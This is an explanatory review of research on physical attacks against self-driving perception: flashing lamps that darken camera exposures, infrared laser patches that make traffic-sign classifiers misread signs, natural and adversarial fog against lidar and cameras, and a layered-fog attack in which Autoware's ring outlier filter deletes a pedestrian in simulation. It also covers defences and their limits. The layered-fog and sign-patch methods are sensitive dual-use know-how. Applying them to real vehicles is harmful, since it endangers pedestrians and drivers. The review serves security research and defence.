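Under FLASH, a bright lamp can make a camera's picture slightly darker than it is with the lamp off. In a dim room, a Wyze security camera's median image brightness was 11.2 with the lamp off, 68.2 with steady light, 81.5 with irregular flashing and 9.0 under FLASH. The camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared mode in all ten FLASH trials, but in none of the ten trials with steady light or the ten with irregular flashing. This is good evidence that the timing of the flashes matters, not just their brightness.

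The team tested seven cameras indoors, all stationary and 2 metres from the lamp. Compared with steady light, brightness fell by at least 80% in 50.0% of frames on an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% on the Wyze. Compared with irregular flashing, the figures were 24.9% and 33.5%. These figures overstate how much the attack hides, because the lamp was already lighting the comparison picture. Turning the lamp off would also meet the 80% threshold on the Wyze, where brightness was 11.2 with the lamp off, 84% below the 68.2 in the comparison picture.

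Most of the other cameras did not go dark in this way. Two mainly became brighter, and one lost contrast in parts of the picture. A camera that did not merge exposures lost at least half its brightness relative to steady light in 27.0% of frames, though an 80% loss was rare. Some of the disturbance therefore comes from how the camera generally reacts to flashing light, not from the merging.

Distance is the main limit. In a simulated night scene, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. With the lamp 4 metres away, it darkened the picture by 15% to 80%, depending on the lamp's power. By day, the change stayed below about 8% even at the closest distance. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a lamp at the roadside would have little time to affect it. A car waiting at a junction at night would be an easier target.

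The test closest to driving used OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, running on its usual device, the comma 3X. The vehicle was parked outdoors, 3 metres from the lamp. The part of the picture that contained a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23.0% of frames, and the contrast between the cone and its background fell by up to 90.8%. Without the flashes, OpenPilot's screen showed either a planned path in green or a blocked path in red, but under FLASH it showed neither. Because the vehicle never moved and Domeke and colleagues did not examine the software's internal decisions, the experiment does not show whether the system would have braked, handed control back to the driver or carried on.

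One defence is a program that compares the exposures before the camera merges them and discards any that doesn't match the others. In simulated night scenes with three exposures each, it found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the picture's brightness fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. A manufacturer would have to build this check into the camera, because the driving software receives only the merged image. Some newer sensors avoid the problem by capturing the bright and dark parts of a scene at the same moment.

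## Infrared laser light reflected off traffic signs

A traffic sign is an easier target for a laser than the camera lens of a moving car because the sign is stationary. In *Invisible Reflections* (2024), Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues aimed an infrared laser at a sign so that the reflection reached the car's camera. The sign looks normal to a person, but a camera without an infrared filter records a coloured patch on it, which can make the software misread or miss the sign.

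### Light that only the camera records

People can't see light with wavelengths above roughly 760 to 780 nanometres, but the silicon in an image sensor responds to wavelengths up to about 1,000 nanometres. The red, green and blue filters over the pixels all let some of this near-infrared light through, and the camera records it as visible light. It appears in the picture as a false colour, usually purple, magenta or orange, depending on the sensor. Most ordinary cameras have an extra filter that blocks infrared to keep colours accurate, but some carmakers leave it out because the additional light helps the camera at night.

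Laser light reflected off a sign produces speckle, a grainy pattern of bright and dark spots. The laser's light waves are in step with each other, but the sign's surface is slightly rough, so the reflected waves reinforce each other in some places and cancel out in others.

The software then has to recognise a sign with an extra shape on it. Depending on the camera, it misread a stop sign as a yield, no-entry or no-U-turn sign. It misread most of the altered speed-limit signs as stop signs, and the researchers suspect this is because the round patch resembles a stop sign. The attacker can't choose which wrong label the software assigns, and the researchers counted any error as a success.

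### Searching for the right patch

Patches at random positions on a stop sign fooled one of four recognition programs 20% of the time and the other three never. To find better positions, Sato and colleagues recorded the speckle by subtracting pictures taken without the laser from pictures taken with it, as Liu's group later did for the stripes in *L-HAWK*. They did this for several sizes and brightness levels, and used a neural network designed for slow-motion video to generate the ones in between. A program could then add a realistic patch anywhere on a picture of the sign and solve

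minimise, over position, size and brightness, the average confidence in the correct label

The average covers copies of the picture with random changes in rotation, brightness and noise, so that the patch still works when the view changes slightly. The search has only four numbers to choose, two of them for the position, so it generally finds the best combination.

The search is black-box, but the attacker still needs a camera similar to the car's and confidence scores from the car's recognition software or similar software.

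### Results indoors

The indoor tests used two real aluminium signs, an American stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. The camera and the laser each stood 3 metres from the sign, in dim artificial light of 100 lux. The researchers tried four recognition programs on each sign. Some were single-stage detectors, which find and label a sign in one step. The others were classifiers from two-stage systems, which label a sign after a separate detector has cut it out of the picture. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in all eight combinations of sign and program.

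Some of these programs were easy to fool. One speed-limit detector scored only 18.3 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure without any attack, and random patches also fooled it every time.

The stop-sign attack was also sensitive to changes in conditions. A patch designed for 100 lux worked reliably up to 230 lux, but much less often in brighter light. With a patch designed for 6 metres, the detector YOLOv3 missed the stop sign from that distance but found it every time from 4, 5 and 7 metres. Patches designed for one classifier never fooled two others, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. The speed-limit attack worked in nearly all the corresponding tests, probably because the patch contrasts more with a white sign than with a red one.

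Moving the camera sideways changes the speckle it records. With the camera 1.5 metres to the side of the laser, one classifier read the stop sign correctly at every distance tested. Sato and colleagues consider this a minor problem because a lane is only 3 to 3.6 metres wide. But a camera in the middle of such a lane is 1.5 to 1.8 metres from its edge, and a laser beside the road would be even farther from the camera.

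### Results with a moving car

For the outdoor tests, the researchers drove a car with a camera towards each sign, starting 12 metres away. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the classifier gave the wrong label. ARTS, GTSRB and LISA are the collections of sign pictures used to train the classifiers.

| Light and speed | Stop sign, ARTS | Stop sign, GTSRB | Speed limit, ARTS | Speed limit, LISA |
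|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, 5 km/h | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Night, 8 km/h | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Night, 13 km/h | 100% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Day, 5 km/h | 98% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Day, 8 km/h | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Day, 13 km/h | 91% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of at least 80.5% is the lowest result here, before rounding. A second automotive camera gave between 89% and 100%.

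At 50 km/h, a car would have to start braking for a stop sign before reaching the point where these tests began. The tests measured only the classifier's output, and no driving software controlled the car.

The daytime light averaged 982 lux, as on a very dull day. Direct sunlight is about a hundred times as bright, and the researchers doubt that the attack would work in strong sun without a much more dangerous laser. The laser was also close to the sign, 3 metres away at night and 1.5 metres by day. In a separate stationary test, the attack worked from up to 25 metres, but that test covered only the speed-limit sign and one classifier.

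In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected a computed pattern onto signs with an infrared lamp instead of a laser. This gave the attacker more control than in earlier work, since the pattern could target particular errors, such as making a 100 km/h limit read as 30. The car also moved faster, approaching from 30 metres away at 30 km/h. The classifier read a speed limit as the intended lower one in 98% of frames, and a stop sign as a speed limit in 84.5%. The outdoor light was again about 1,000 lux.

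### Which cameras have a filter

All of these attacks depend on the camera having no infrared filter. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (*The Spectrum Strikes Back*, 2026) tested this by placing a spinning display of infrared LEDs in front of a stop sign and photographing it using the same type of image sensor with and without a filter. Two classifiers misread every picture taken without the filter, but correctly read every picture taken with it, with an average confidence of about 93%. A filter blocks light by wavelength, whatever the source, so it should also stop a laser if it covers the laser's wavelength.

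It is unclear how many cars have such a filter, because manufacturers rarely publish this information. Sato and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the Tesla Model 3 has none, based on an earlier study. In their conference slides, they add that they confirmed the lack of a filter in one car on the market, which they don't name. Zimmer and colleagues list Mobileye and Mercedes among the companies that choose infrared-sensitive cameras. They informed both companies of their findings, along with Tesla and the sensor makers Sony and OnSemi.

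The test cameras don't settle the question either. Sato's group used four cameras, two of them automotive. They had removed the filter from at least the second automotive camera, so its results may not apply to the version sold.

Besides adding to the price, filters reduce the light available at night and can make lane markings harder to detect, according to Zimmer and colleagues. Kühr and colleagues note that adding them to cars already on the road may not be feasible. Some newer sensors are meant to capture accurate colours by day while remaining sensitive to infrared at night, but none of the three studies tested whether they would resist these attacks.

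### A certificate for the wrong answer

Sato and colleagues also tested PatchCleanser, a certified defence. Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer. PatchCleanser assumes that an attacker can alter only one patch, up to a given size, anywhere in the picture.

PatchCleanser covers part of the picture with one mask at a time, using a set of masks arranged so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is. It classifies each masked version, then repeats the process with two masks at a time. If every two-mask version gets the same label, PatchCleanser certifies that label.

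PatchCleanser only works if the classifier can still recognise a picture with pieces missing. It often can with a photograph of an animal, but the meaning of a traffic sign may depend on a single digit. Altering the left side of the 3 can turn a limit of 35 mph into 85. In one example, the classifier labelled a stop sign "yield" in all 36 masked versions, so PatchCleanser certified the wrong answer.

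The researchers tried two limits, each a share of the picture. The table shows how often PatchCleanser certified a wrong label, averaged over both signs and the classifiers tested on each.

| Assumed limit | Signs without the laser | Signs under attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, slightly smaller than the laser patch | 13% | 54% | 33.5% |
| 4%, large enough to cover the laser patch | 29% | 71% | 50% |

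The 33.5% in the paper's abstract is therefore an average that includes signs with no laser on them. The attacks in this test were simulated, unlike those in the rest of the study.

The laser patch exceeded the assumed limit, but raising the limit enough to cover it made wrong certificates more common, even on signs without the laser. Sato and colleagues think the main cause is that larger masks hide more of the sign.

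The mathematics behind the guarantee can still be sound, but the guarantee applies to a sign only if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. At the 4% limit, no sign met that condition, even without an attack. The masked versions of a sign can all produce the same wrong label, so their agreement does not show that the label is correct.

The size of the patch may have mattered in one case. At the 2% limit, PatchCleanser correctly certified 64% of the ordinary stop-sign pictures with the ARTS classifier. When the signs were attacked, it correctly certified none and gave 90% a wrong certificate. The classifier did better without the defence, reading all the attacked signs correctly.

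An attacker also has no reason to keep the patches as small as the researchers did in this simulated test. Some of the real patches outdoors were more than twice as wide. Larger stickers are easier to notice, but infrared patches are invisible to people at any size.

### Looking for speckle

The researchers' own detector looks for the physical traces of laser light. In the part of the picture that contains the sign, it selects the areas whose colour matches the infrared patch as that camera records it. It then keeps only those where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next, as it does in speckle. If more than 1% of the selected area is this grainy, the detector reports an attack.

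They tested it on 150 daytime pictures and 150 taken at night, half of each under attack. It caught 96% of the attacks by day, with false alarms on 2.7% of the ordinary pictures. At night it caught 92%, with 6.7% false alarms. (The slides give 98% for daytime detection, but that doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 75 attacked pictures, whereas 96% is exactly 72.)

These false-alarm rates are too high for a detector that checks every frame. At 30 frames a second, a sign in view for three seconds would produce two or three false alarms by day and about six at night. Requiring an alarm in several consecutive frames might not help much, because the same sign in the same light may well cause the same error in each frame. The test also covered only one camera, and the expected colours must be measured again for each type of sensor.

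Kühr and colleagues' detector looks for a magenta fringe around overexposed areas. It raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 ordinary pictures, but its detection rate ranged from 55% to 99% depending on the test. Unlike the detector from Sato's group, it doesn't rely on speckle. LEDs and ordinary lamps produce far less speckle than a laser, so the Sato group's detector would probably miss attacks that use them.

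## What fog, mist and rain do to lidar and cameras

Fog scatters light, which weakens the light a sensor needs and adds stray light that interferes with it. Fog affects every camera and lidar pointed through it, whereas an attacker with a laser has to keep a narrow beam on one lens. The same few equations describe natural fog and a cloud that someone releases in front of a car, so research on ordinary weather also helps in assessing deliberate attacks.

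### A weaker echo and a false one

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so in uniform fog the share of the echo that survives is

surviving share = exp(−2αR)

Here R is the distance to the object in metres, and α, the extinction coefficient, measures how quickly the fog removes light. The echo also weakens with distance, as it does in clear air.

Weather reports give visibility instead of α. The standard measure is the meteorological optical range, the distance at which only 5% of the light, or one part in twenty, still gets through:

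meteorological optical range = ln 20/α ≈ 3/α

In fog dense enough to cut visibility to 50 metres, the extinction coefficient α is about 0.06 per metre. An object 30 metres away then returns exp(−2 × 0.06 × 30), or about 2.7%, of the lidar signal it would return in clear air. A one-metre layer of the same fog removes only about 11% of the signal.

*First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) calculates the loss by adding up α along the pulse's path. (SOTIF means "safety of the intended functionality".) A thin cloud can therefore block as much light as a deeper one if it is dense enough. To match 30 metres of the fog in the example, a one-metre screen would have to be 30 times as dense, with a visibility of about 1.7 metres. Hiding a pedestrian behind a thin screen of artificial fog thus requires a cloud far denser than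 natural fog usually is.

The droplets also scatter some of each pulse back to the lidar (backscatter). The returning signal then has two peaks, one from the object and one from the fog. The fog's peak comes from close to the sensor, where the pulse is still strong. If that peak is higher than the object's, a lidar that keeps only the strongest return records the fog, and a point that belongs on a car 30 metres away appears near the lidar instead. The removal attack by Cao's group uses laser pulses to replace the true echo in much the same way.

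Denser fog makes both problems worse. In the model that Li and colleagues use, halving the visibility doubles the backscatter from each metre of fog. It also squares the share of the object's echo that gets through the fog. In the example, that share drops from 17% to 2.7% when visibility falls from 100 to 50 metres.

The surroundings determine where the false points appear. Li and colleagues simulated a car in fog with 50 metres' visibility. At an open junction, the fog points formed a ring around the car. With a building nearby on the right, the ring became a half-circle, because the wall's echo was stronger than the fog's. When the car drove uphill, many forward pulses went into open air and the fog points gathered in front of the car, where false points matter most.

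### Cameras lose contrast

For a camera, the usual formula is Koschmieder's law:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−αd)

I is the brightness of a pixel in fog, J is its brightness in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t is the share of an object's light that reaches the camera from distance d. For a nearby object t is close to 1, and the picture hardly changes. For a distant object t approaches 0, and the camera records almost nothing but fog.

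Fog reduces the contrast in a camera image. Suppose a pedestrian has a brightness of 50 on a scale of 0 to 255 and stands in front of a wall with a brightness of 150. Both are about 30 metres away, the visibility is 50 metres and the fog has a brightness of 200. The transmission is then 17%, so the pedestrian appears at about 175 and the wall at about 192. The difference between them shrinks from 100 to 17, in proportion to the transmission, because the fog adds the same amount of light to both.

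The light that a camera records from an object crosses the fog only once, so the lidar's surviving share is the square of the camera's. These figures assume the same α for both sensors and an object 30 metres away:

| Visibility | Object's light reaching the camera | Lidar echo compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 64% | 41% |
| 100 m | 41% | 17% |
| 50 m | 17% | 2.7% |
| 20 m | 1.1% | 0.01% |

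A lidar needs an echo strong enough to stand out from noise and backscatter, while a camera needs enough contrast for its software to recognise a shape, so the table doesn't show which sensor fails first.

Fog is also nearly colourless. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, analysed more than 2,000 real daytime pictures of fog and found almost equal amounts of red, green and blue in the fog's light. Fog droplets are large compared with the wavelengths of visible light, so they scatter all colours about equally. Some earlier simulators took the fog's colour from the sky in the original photograph, which gave the picture a blue tint.

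### Why radar is little affected

Car radar commonly works at 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, so the radar waves are at least a hundred times longer and pass through with hardly any loss. Lidar uses wavelengths of 905 or 1,550 nanometres, close to the size of the smallest droplets, and fog scatters this light strongly.

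In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) relied on this difference when they built a simulated driving dataset with three densities of fog. They altered the camera and lidar data but left the radar data unchanged. Adding radar to a detector that used cameras and lidar raised its score by about 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1 at every density, with the smallest gain in the densest fog.

The radar data were clear by design, so the results do not show how radar performs in fog. They may also understate how much radar can help, because the simulated radar faced forward, covered fewer than half of the vehicles within range, and did not record the strength of each object's reflection, which many fusion methods use.

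### How far detection falls in simulated fog

FogDrive contains 666 scenes, each shown in clear air and in three densities of fog, with visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. The four versions of a scene are otherwise identical, so any difference in detection comes from the fog. Panwar and colleagues trained one camera detector on the clear pictures and another for each density of fog. The table gives their mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms.

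| Visibility | Trained on clear pictures | Trained on the same fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.692 | not applicable |
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.647 |

The detector trained on clear pictures lost 19% of its score in the lightest fog and 61% in the densest. Most of the loss came from missed vehicles. It found 62% of vehicles in clear air but only 25% at 50 metres' visibility. The detector trained on the densest fog found 59%, so the picture still contained much of the information needed to detect them.

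In fog with 100 metres' visibility, the detector trained on fog scored higher than the other detector did in clear air. Panwar and colleagues think this is because the dataset labels only vehicles within 100 metres, and fog hides the distracting background behind them. The dataset doesn't label pedestrians, who are smaller than vehicles and probably harder to detect.

Mohamed and Huang did include pedestrians in their tests. Their program, Clear2Fog, adds computed fog to real photographs, here from a public Waymo dataset. At 150 metres' visibility, the score of a detector trained on clear pictures fell from 0.335 to 0.264 overall and from 0.349 to 0.274 for pedestrians. Both losses are about a fifth, similar to FogDrive's at 165 metres. A second detector lost only 13%, so the effect of fog also depends on the software.

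Panwar and colleagues found that their simulated lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 metres when visibility was 50 metres, so they tested their lidar detectors only within 40 metres. A detector trained on a mixture of fog densities scored 0.92 in the lightest fog and 0.76 in the densest. These scores don't measure the loss of range. A car that sees 36 metres ahead, takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in time only if it travels at 65 km/h or less.

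Li and colleagues tested how fog affects driving in CARLA, an open-source simulator. CARLA's own fog changes only the camera pictures, so they added its effect on lidar. They ran InterFuser, a driving system that uses both sensors, through eight traffic scenarios ten times each. At 50 metres' visibility, it passed 76.3% of the runs with fog in the camera pictures alone and 50% with fog in the lidar data as well. A simulator that leaves out the lidar effect can make a system look much safer in fog than it is.

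They also let a search program vary the traffic and lighting until Apollo failed in fog with 30 metres' visibility. In one case, Apollo detected a slower car from a distance, then lost it among the fog points close to its own vehicle and drove into it. In another, the fog points at a tunnel entrance merged with the stone wall beside it, and Apollo stopped for a long time in front of the supposed obstacle. So ordinary fog can cause the same two errors as laser attacks. The program was designed to find failures, so these cases don't show how often fog would cause them.

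### Simulated fog and real fog

All of these results depend on how closely computed fog resembles the real thing. Mohamed and Huang tested this with 1,140 pictures of real fog from a dataset called Seeing Through Fog. They compared three versions of one detector, all of which they had trained on Waymo photographs:

| Training pictures | Score in real fog |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.065 |
| Computed fog, 150 m visibility | 0.063 |
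| Computed fog, 50 to 300 m visibility | 0.059 |

Training on simulated fog did not improve results on pictures of real fog, although it had clearly helped when the test pictures also contained simulated fog. Training on Multifog KITTI, an older set of simulated fog pictures, did not help either. The very low scores don't measure the effect of real fog alone, because the test pictures also came from different places than the training pictures. But this difference affected all three versions, and the two trained on simulated fog should still have scored higher than the third if that fog resembled real fog closely enough.

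Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of pictures with computed fog, one from Clear2Fog and one from Multifog KITTI. The participants chose Clear2Fog's as more realistic 93% of the time, but the detectors did not benefit from the greater realism. The researchers suggest that people judge a picture largely by its overall colour and consistency, while detectors rely on features of the objects.

Computed fog was slightly more useful as preparation for training on real fog. A detector trained only on real fog scored 0.255. Training it first on computed fog lowered the score at the usual settings, but raised it when the researchers increased the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the network. The largest gain, the 0.0117 reported in the abstract, came from Multifog KITTI. The best gain from Clear2Fog in the same comparison was 0.0057.

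These results cast doubt on FogDrive's most encouraging finding, that a detector trained on fog recovers nearly all the performance it had lost. Panwar and colleagues trained and tested the detector with the same simulator, and they caution that results from their dataset need checking against real measurements. It is well established that fog impairs detection, but the size of the drop at a given visibility is much less certain.

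### Fog computed to turn the steering wheel

An early attempt to treat fog as an adversarial example was Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*. They attacked two neural networks that look at a picture of the road and output an angle for the steering wheel. A second kind of network, a CycleGAN, learned to turn sunny pictures into foggy ones. While training it, the researchers rewarded it for changing the steering angle. In simplified form, they solved

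minimise (1 − w) × (loss of realism) + w × (0.5 − change in steering angle)

Angles are in radians, so 0.5 is about 30 degrees. The weight w controls the balance between the two goals and was set to 0.2 because higher values spoiled the pictures.

On the resulting pictures, the two steering networks were off by an average of 1.81 and 1.88 radians, or more than 100 degrees at the steering wheel. After training on such fog, the errors fell to 0.17 and 0.20 radians. The paper also reports an average change of nearly 1 radian between ordinary computed fog and computed fog made to mislead the network. It gives no average for the change between a clear picture and ordinary computed fog, so it's unclear how much of the error came from the fog and how much from the pattern hidden in it.

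The CycleGAN could change any pixel, and it needed access to the steering network during training. A person with a fog machine can't shape a cloud so precisely. The pictures were only 128 pixels wide, and ten people who took part in a test rated the fog as realistic in about 48% of their judgements. Machiraju and Balasubramanian presented the method mainly as a way to test driving software. Their attack is closer to a digital adversarial example in the style of fog than to an environmental attack.

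### Mist and smoke around a car

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, began by recording lidar scans of a parked car 10 metres from the sensor in an open factory building while they sprayed water mist or released smoke beside the car. They call the recordings ROLiD.

The front of the car returned 757 points without mist and between 274 and 325 with it, a loss of 57% to 64%. The strongest spray removed only slightly more points than the weakest, and moving the mist nearer to the lidar or the car made little difference.

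A loss of this size does not necessarily hide a car. Sun's group found detectors that still recognised a car from 38 points, and here at least 274 were left. But mist also adds points, which can change the car's apparent shape.

Zheng and colleagues simulated the attack on detectors. They trained a neural network on the recordings to generate similar mist and smoke, then attached these clouds to cars in scans from the KITTI and nuScenes datasets. Where a cloud point and a car point lay in the same direction from the sensor, they kept only the nearer one. They used 3,000 scans from each dataset, with three versions of each cloud.

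| Dataset | Detectors tested | Success with mist | Success with smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 6 | 86% to 95% | 76% to 91% |
| nuScenes | 6 | 83% to 93% | 81% to 93% |

One of the KITTI detectors also used camera images, and the mist attack still succeeded against it 95% of the time. But the researchers describe adding the mist only to the lidar data, so the camera apparently had a clear view of a car that real mist would have partly hidden.

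The definition of a successful attack was also loose. A car counted as hidden if the detector's confidence fell to 0.5 or below, or if the detector's box and the true box shared 70% or less of the total volume they covered. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box of the right size that is 80 centimetres too far forward fails this test, although the self-driving car's software would still have an obstacle to brake for. The success rates therefore include both cars that the detector missed and cars that it found in slightly the wrong place.

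The attack's success depended heavily on the cloud's position and angle. In a smaller test with one KITTI detector, clouds on both visible sides of the car succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 55% to 61% for a cloud on one side or at a corner. Turning a cloud by 40 degrees roughly halved its success rate against the same detector, although the nuScenes detectors were less sensitive to the angle. The clouds were simulated, so the researchers could attach them exactly where they wanted, but outdoors, wind would move a cloud and a moving car would leave it behind.

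Zheng and colleagues also trained a detector with misty scans and concluded that this made it more robust. But they tested it only on clean scans, where its accuracy hardly changed, so their results don't show that the extra training helps in mist.

### Rain and laser spoofing

Raindrops are much larger than fog droplets and farther apart. One lidar pulse may hit a drop and produce a stray point while neighbouring pulses pass through. Capraru and colleagues (2026) argue that rain can also help a laser spoofer, because an injection attack then needs fewer false points to succeed.

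This is plausible, since Sun's group found that detectors accept sparse fakes even in clear weather. If rain also thins out the points from real cars, software that requires a dense cluster before it reports a car would miss even more real ones.

A spoofer also has an advantage in any weather that weakens light, because the false pulse travels through it only once, while the lidar's own pulse has to travel out and back. In fog with 50 metres' visibility, light from a spoofer's laser 30 metres away reaches the lidar at 17% of its clear-air strength, while the echo from a real object at the same distance returns at 2.7%. The false pulse is therefore about six times as strong relative to the real echo as it would be in clear air. The same fog also weakens the lidar pulses that the spoofer has to detect to time the attack, which can make the attack harder to carry out.

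## The fog-machine experiments on hiding a pedestrian

If a car's lidar detects a cloud of artificial fog, the car treats the cloud as an obstacle and stops, so a pedestrian behind it is not harmed. Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues describe a way around this, which they named the Adversarial Fog Attack, in *A Novel Attack Exploiting the Vulnerabilities of LiDAR Point Cloud Pre-Processing Filters*, a 2024 poster from Waseda University in Tokyo. They replaced the single cloud with several thin layers of fog separated by clear air. In simulation, the program that removes noise from the lidar data deleted the pedestrian along with the fog, and the car drove on.

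### A check without a neural network

Besides a neural network that labels objects, Autoware has a simpler check for obstacles called density-based obstacle detection. If points remain in the car's path after noise removal, the car treats them as an obstacle and stops or steers around them. The check doesn't identify the object, so a pedestrian, a fallen branch and a cardboard box all have the same effect.

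A check that needs only a cluster of points to stop the car is hard to defeat with attacks that work by confusing a detector. Zheng and colleagues tested their simulated mist and smoke only against neural networks. The real car in their mist recordings still returned at least 274 points, so such a check would probably have stopped the self-driving car.

Autoware runs an outlier filter before this check so that the car doesn't stop for every insect or raindrop. An attacker who can get the filter to remove a pedestrian from the sensor data doesn't have to fool any later stage.

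### How the filter deletes a pedestrian

Each laser in a spinning lidar traces a ring of points as the sensor turns. The filter in question, which Autoware Foundation's *ring_outlier_filter* documents, goes along each ring in the order in which the lidar measured the points and compares the distances of neighbours. Two neighbours belong together if

larger distance ÷ smaller distance < 1.03

Tanaka and colleagues call an unbroken series of such points a "walk". The filter keeps a walk if

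number of points > N, or length from end to end > L

and deletes it otherwise. In 2024, the default values were N = 4 and L = 0.1, presumably in metres.

To see how this can go wrong, suppose twelve neighbouring pulses on one ring point towards a pedestrian 8 metres away, with neighbouring points 3 centimetres apart horizontally.

| Scene | Distances of the twelve points (m) | Walks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
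| Clear air | 8.0 for all twelve | one, with 12 points | kept, car stops |
| One dense cloud | 6.0, 6.1, 6.0, 6.1, 6.2, 6.1, 6.0, 6.0, 6.1, 6.2, 6.1, 6.0 | one, with 12 points | kept, car stops |
| Separate thin layers | 6.0, 6.0, 7.0, 6.5, 6.5, 8.0, 6.0, 7.0, 7.0, 6.5, 8.0, 6.0 | nine, with 1 or 2 points each | all deleted, car drives on |

In the second scene, the cloud hides the pedestrian completely, but the car still stops because the cloud's own points form a long walk, a run of points with no jump in distance. In the third scene, some pulses bounce off one layer of the cloud, some off another, and two reach the pedestrian. The jumps in distance split the points into nine walks, each too short to keep.

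The lidar still recorded twelve points in the third scene, as many as in clear air. Four of them were at exactly 6 metres, but the filter didn't join them into one walk because points at other distances came between them. The filter also treats each ring separately, so it can't use the fact that points on the pedestrian's chest line up with points on the legs.

The limit is a ratio, so it allows larger gaps at greater distances. Two neighbouring points half a metre apart in depth differ by about 6% at 8 metres, so the filter separates them. At 25 metres they differ by only 2%, and the filter joins them. The filter can therefore treat layers as one solid object at a distance, even though it deletes them at close range.

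### Collisions in simulation

Tanaka and colleagues tested the attack in a closed loop with Autoware in AWSIM, a driving simulator. The scene was a city street with a pedestrian behind the fog. They ran five trials for each combination of speed and spacing between the layers.

| Speed | Spacing of the layers | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | closest | 5 of 5 |
| 40 km/h | middle | 1 of 5 |
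| 40 km/h | widest | 0 of 5 |
| 20 km/h | closest | 4 of 5 |
| 60 km/h | closest | 5 of 5 |

At 40 km/h with the closest spacing, the car began to slow down because the filter had not deleted the distant fog. The ratio limit is a likely reason. As the car got nearer, the filter deleted the fog and the car accelerated again. It tried to stop at the end, but too late.

Wider spacing between the layers gave the car more time. After the car drives through the first layers, fewer remain to scatter the points, and it can detect an obstacle again. With wider spacing, this happens farther from the pedestrian. In every trial without a collision, the car slowed down and stopped before reaching the pedestrian.

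A car travelling at 20 km/h can stop within about 5 metres, assuming half a second of reaction time and braking at 6 metres per second squared. The four collisions in five runs at that speed therefore suggest that the car either detected the pedestrian only in the last few metres or braked gently. The poster doesn't give the speed at impact, so it is unclear how severe the collisions were.

With only five trials, a result of 5 out of 5 is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with any true collision rate from about 48% upwards. Even at 48%, five collisions in a row would happen about once in 40 attempts. The evidence for an effect of spacing is stronger. If the closest and widest spacings were equally dangerous, all five collisions would fall at one of the two by chance only about once in 126 times. The middle spacing had a single collision, which is too few to show that it differs from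 the widest. Tanaka and colleagues saw no difference between speeds, but with so few trials they could have missed a large one.

The poster's introduction gives the chance of a collision as "up to" 95%, which doesn't match any of the results. With the closest spacing, the car hit the pedestrian in 14 of 15 trials (93%) across all three speeds, including every trial at two of those speeds.

### The filter settings

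The researchers raised Autoware's default thresholds, N from 4 to 15 and L from 0.1 to 0.2, so that the filter would delete a simulated butterfly. They checked that it still kept pedestrians. The car stopped in all five trials with the widest spacing, so these settings alone did not make it miss the pedestrian.

However, the researchers' thresholds made the filter delete more points. A walk of ten points, 15 centimetres long, would pass both default thresholds but fail both of the researchers'. A car using the defaults might therefore keep enough points in the same fog to detect the pedestrian and stop. The poster reports no driving trials with the default settings, so it's unclear how much of the attack's success depended on the change.

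By May 2026, the defaults of Autoware Foundation's *ring_outlier_filter* had also changed, to a length of 0.05 metres with no minimum number of points listed. A filter that keeps every walk longer than 5 centimetres is harder to exploit, but it also keeps more reflections from insects. An operator whose cars kept braking for insects might raise the thresholds much as the researchers did, so their choice is fairly realistic even if it isn't typical.

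### Solid specks instead of droplets

The simulated fog was made of many small solid objects, so each lidar pulse either hit one or passed through at full strength. Real fog weakens every pulse and reflects a little of it from each layer, so the lidar has to pick one echo out of several.

This difference matters for an attack that relies on scatter. Suppose the lidar keeps the strongest echo. If real layers are thin enough for the pedestrian's echo to be the strongest in every direction, the points form one long walk and the car stops. The car also stops if the first layer is dense enough to return the strongest echo everywhere, because the points from the fog then form a long walk. The points scatter only if the strongest echoes in neighbouring directions come from different layers, which requires patchy fog of intermediate density. The simulation's solid specks produce this scatter almost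 automatically.

More realistic methods of simulating fog existed. In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, Hahner and colleagues (2021) calculated how fog changes the signal that the lidar receives, and used this to turn real clear-weather recordings into foggy ones. Tanaka and colleagues cite that work for the physics but did not use it in their driving trials. The method would also have needed adapting, since it was made for fog all around the car, not for separate layers.

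The poster also left the effect of wind to later work. Wind would probably weaken the attack, because the layers of fog must stay thin and separate. If a gust blew them together into a single cloud, the car would stop and the pedestrian would be safe, although the attacker would still have halted the car. A gust could also blow the fog aside and leave the pedestrian in plain view.

The experiments' other large omission was cameras. Light from the pedestrian crosses the fog once on its way to a camera, rather than twice as a lidar pulse does, so fog layers that cut the lidar echo to 10% would still let through about 32% of that light. The brightness of the fog would affect both whether a camera detector recognised the person and how likely it was to mistake the fog for something else. Even if it recognised the pedestrian, this would help only if the driving software acted on the camera's detection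 without confirmation from the lidar.

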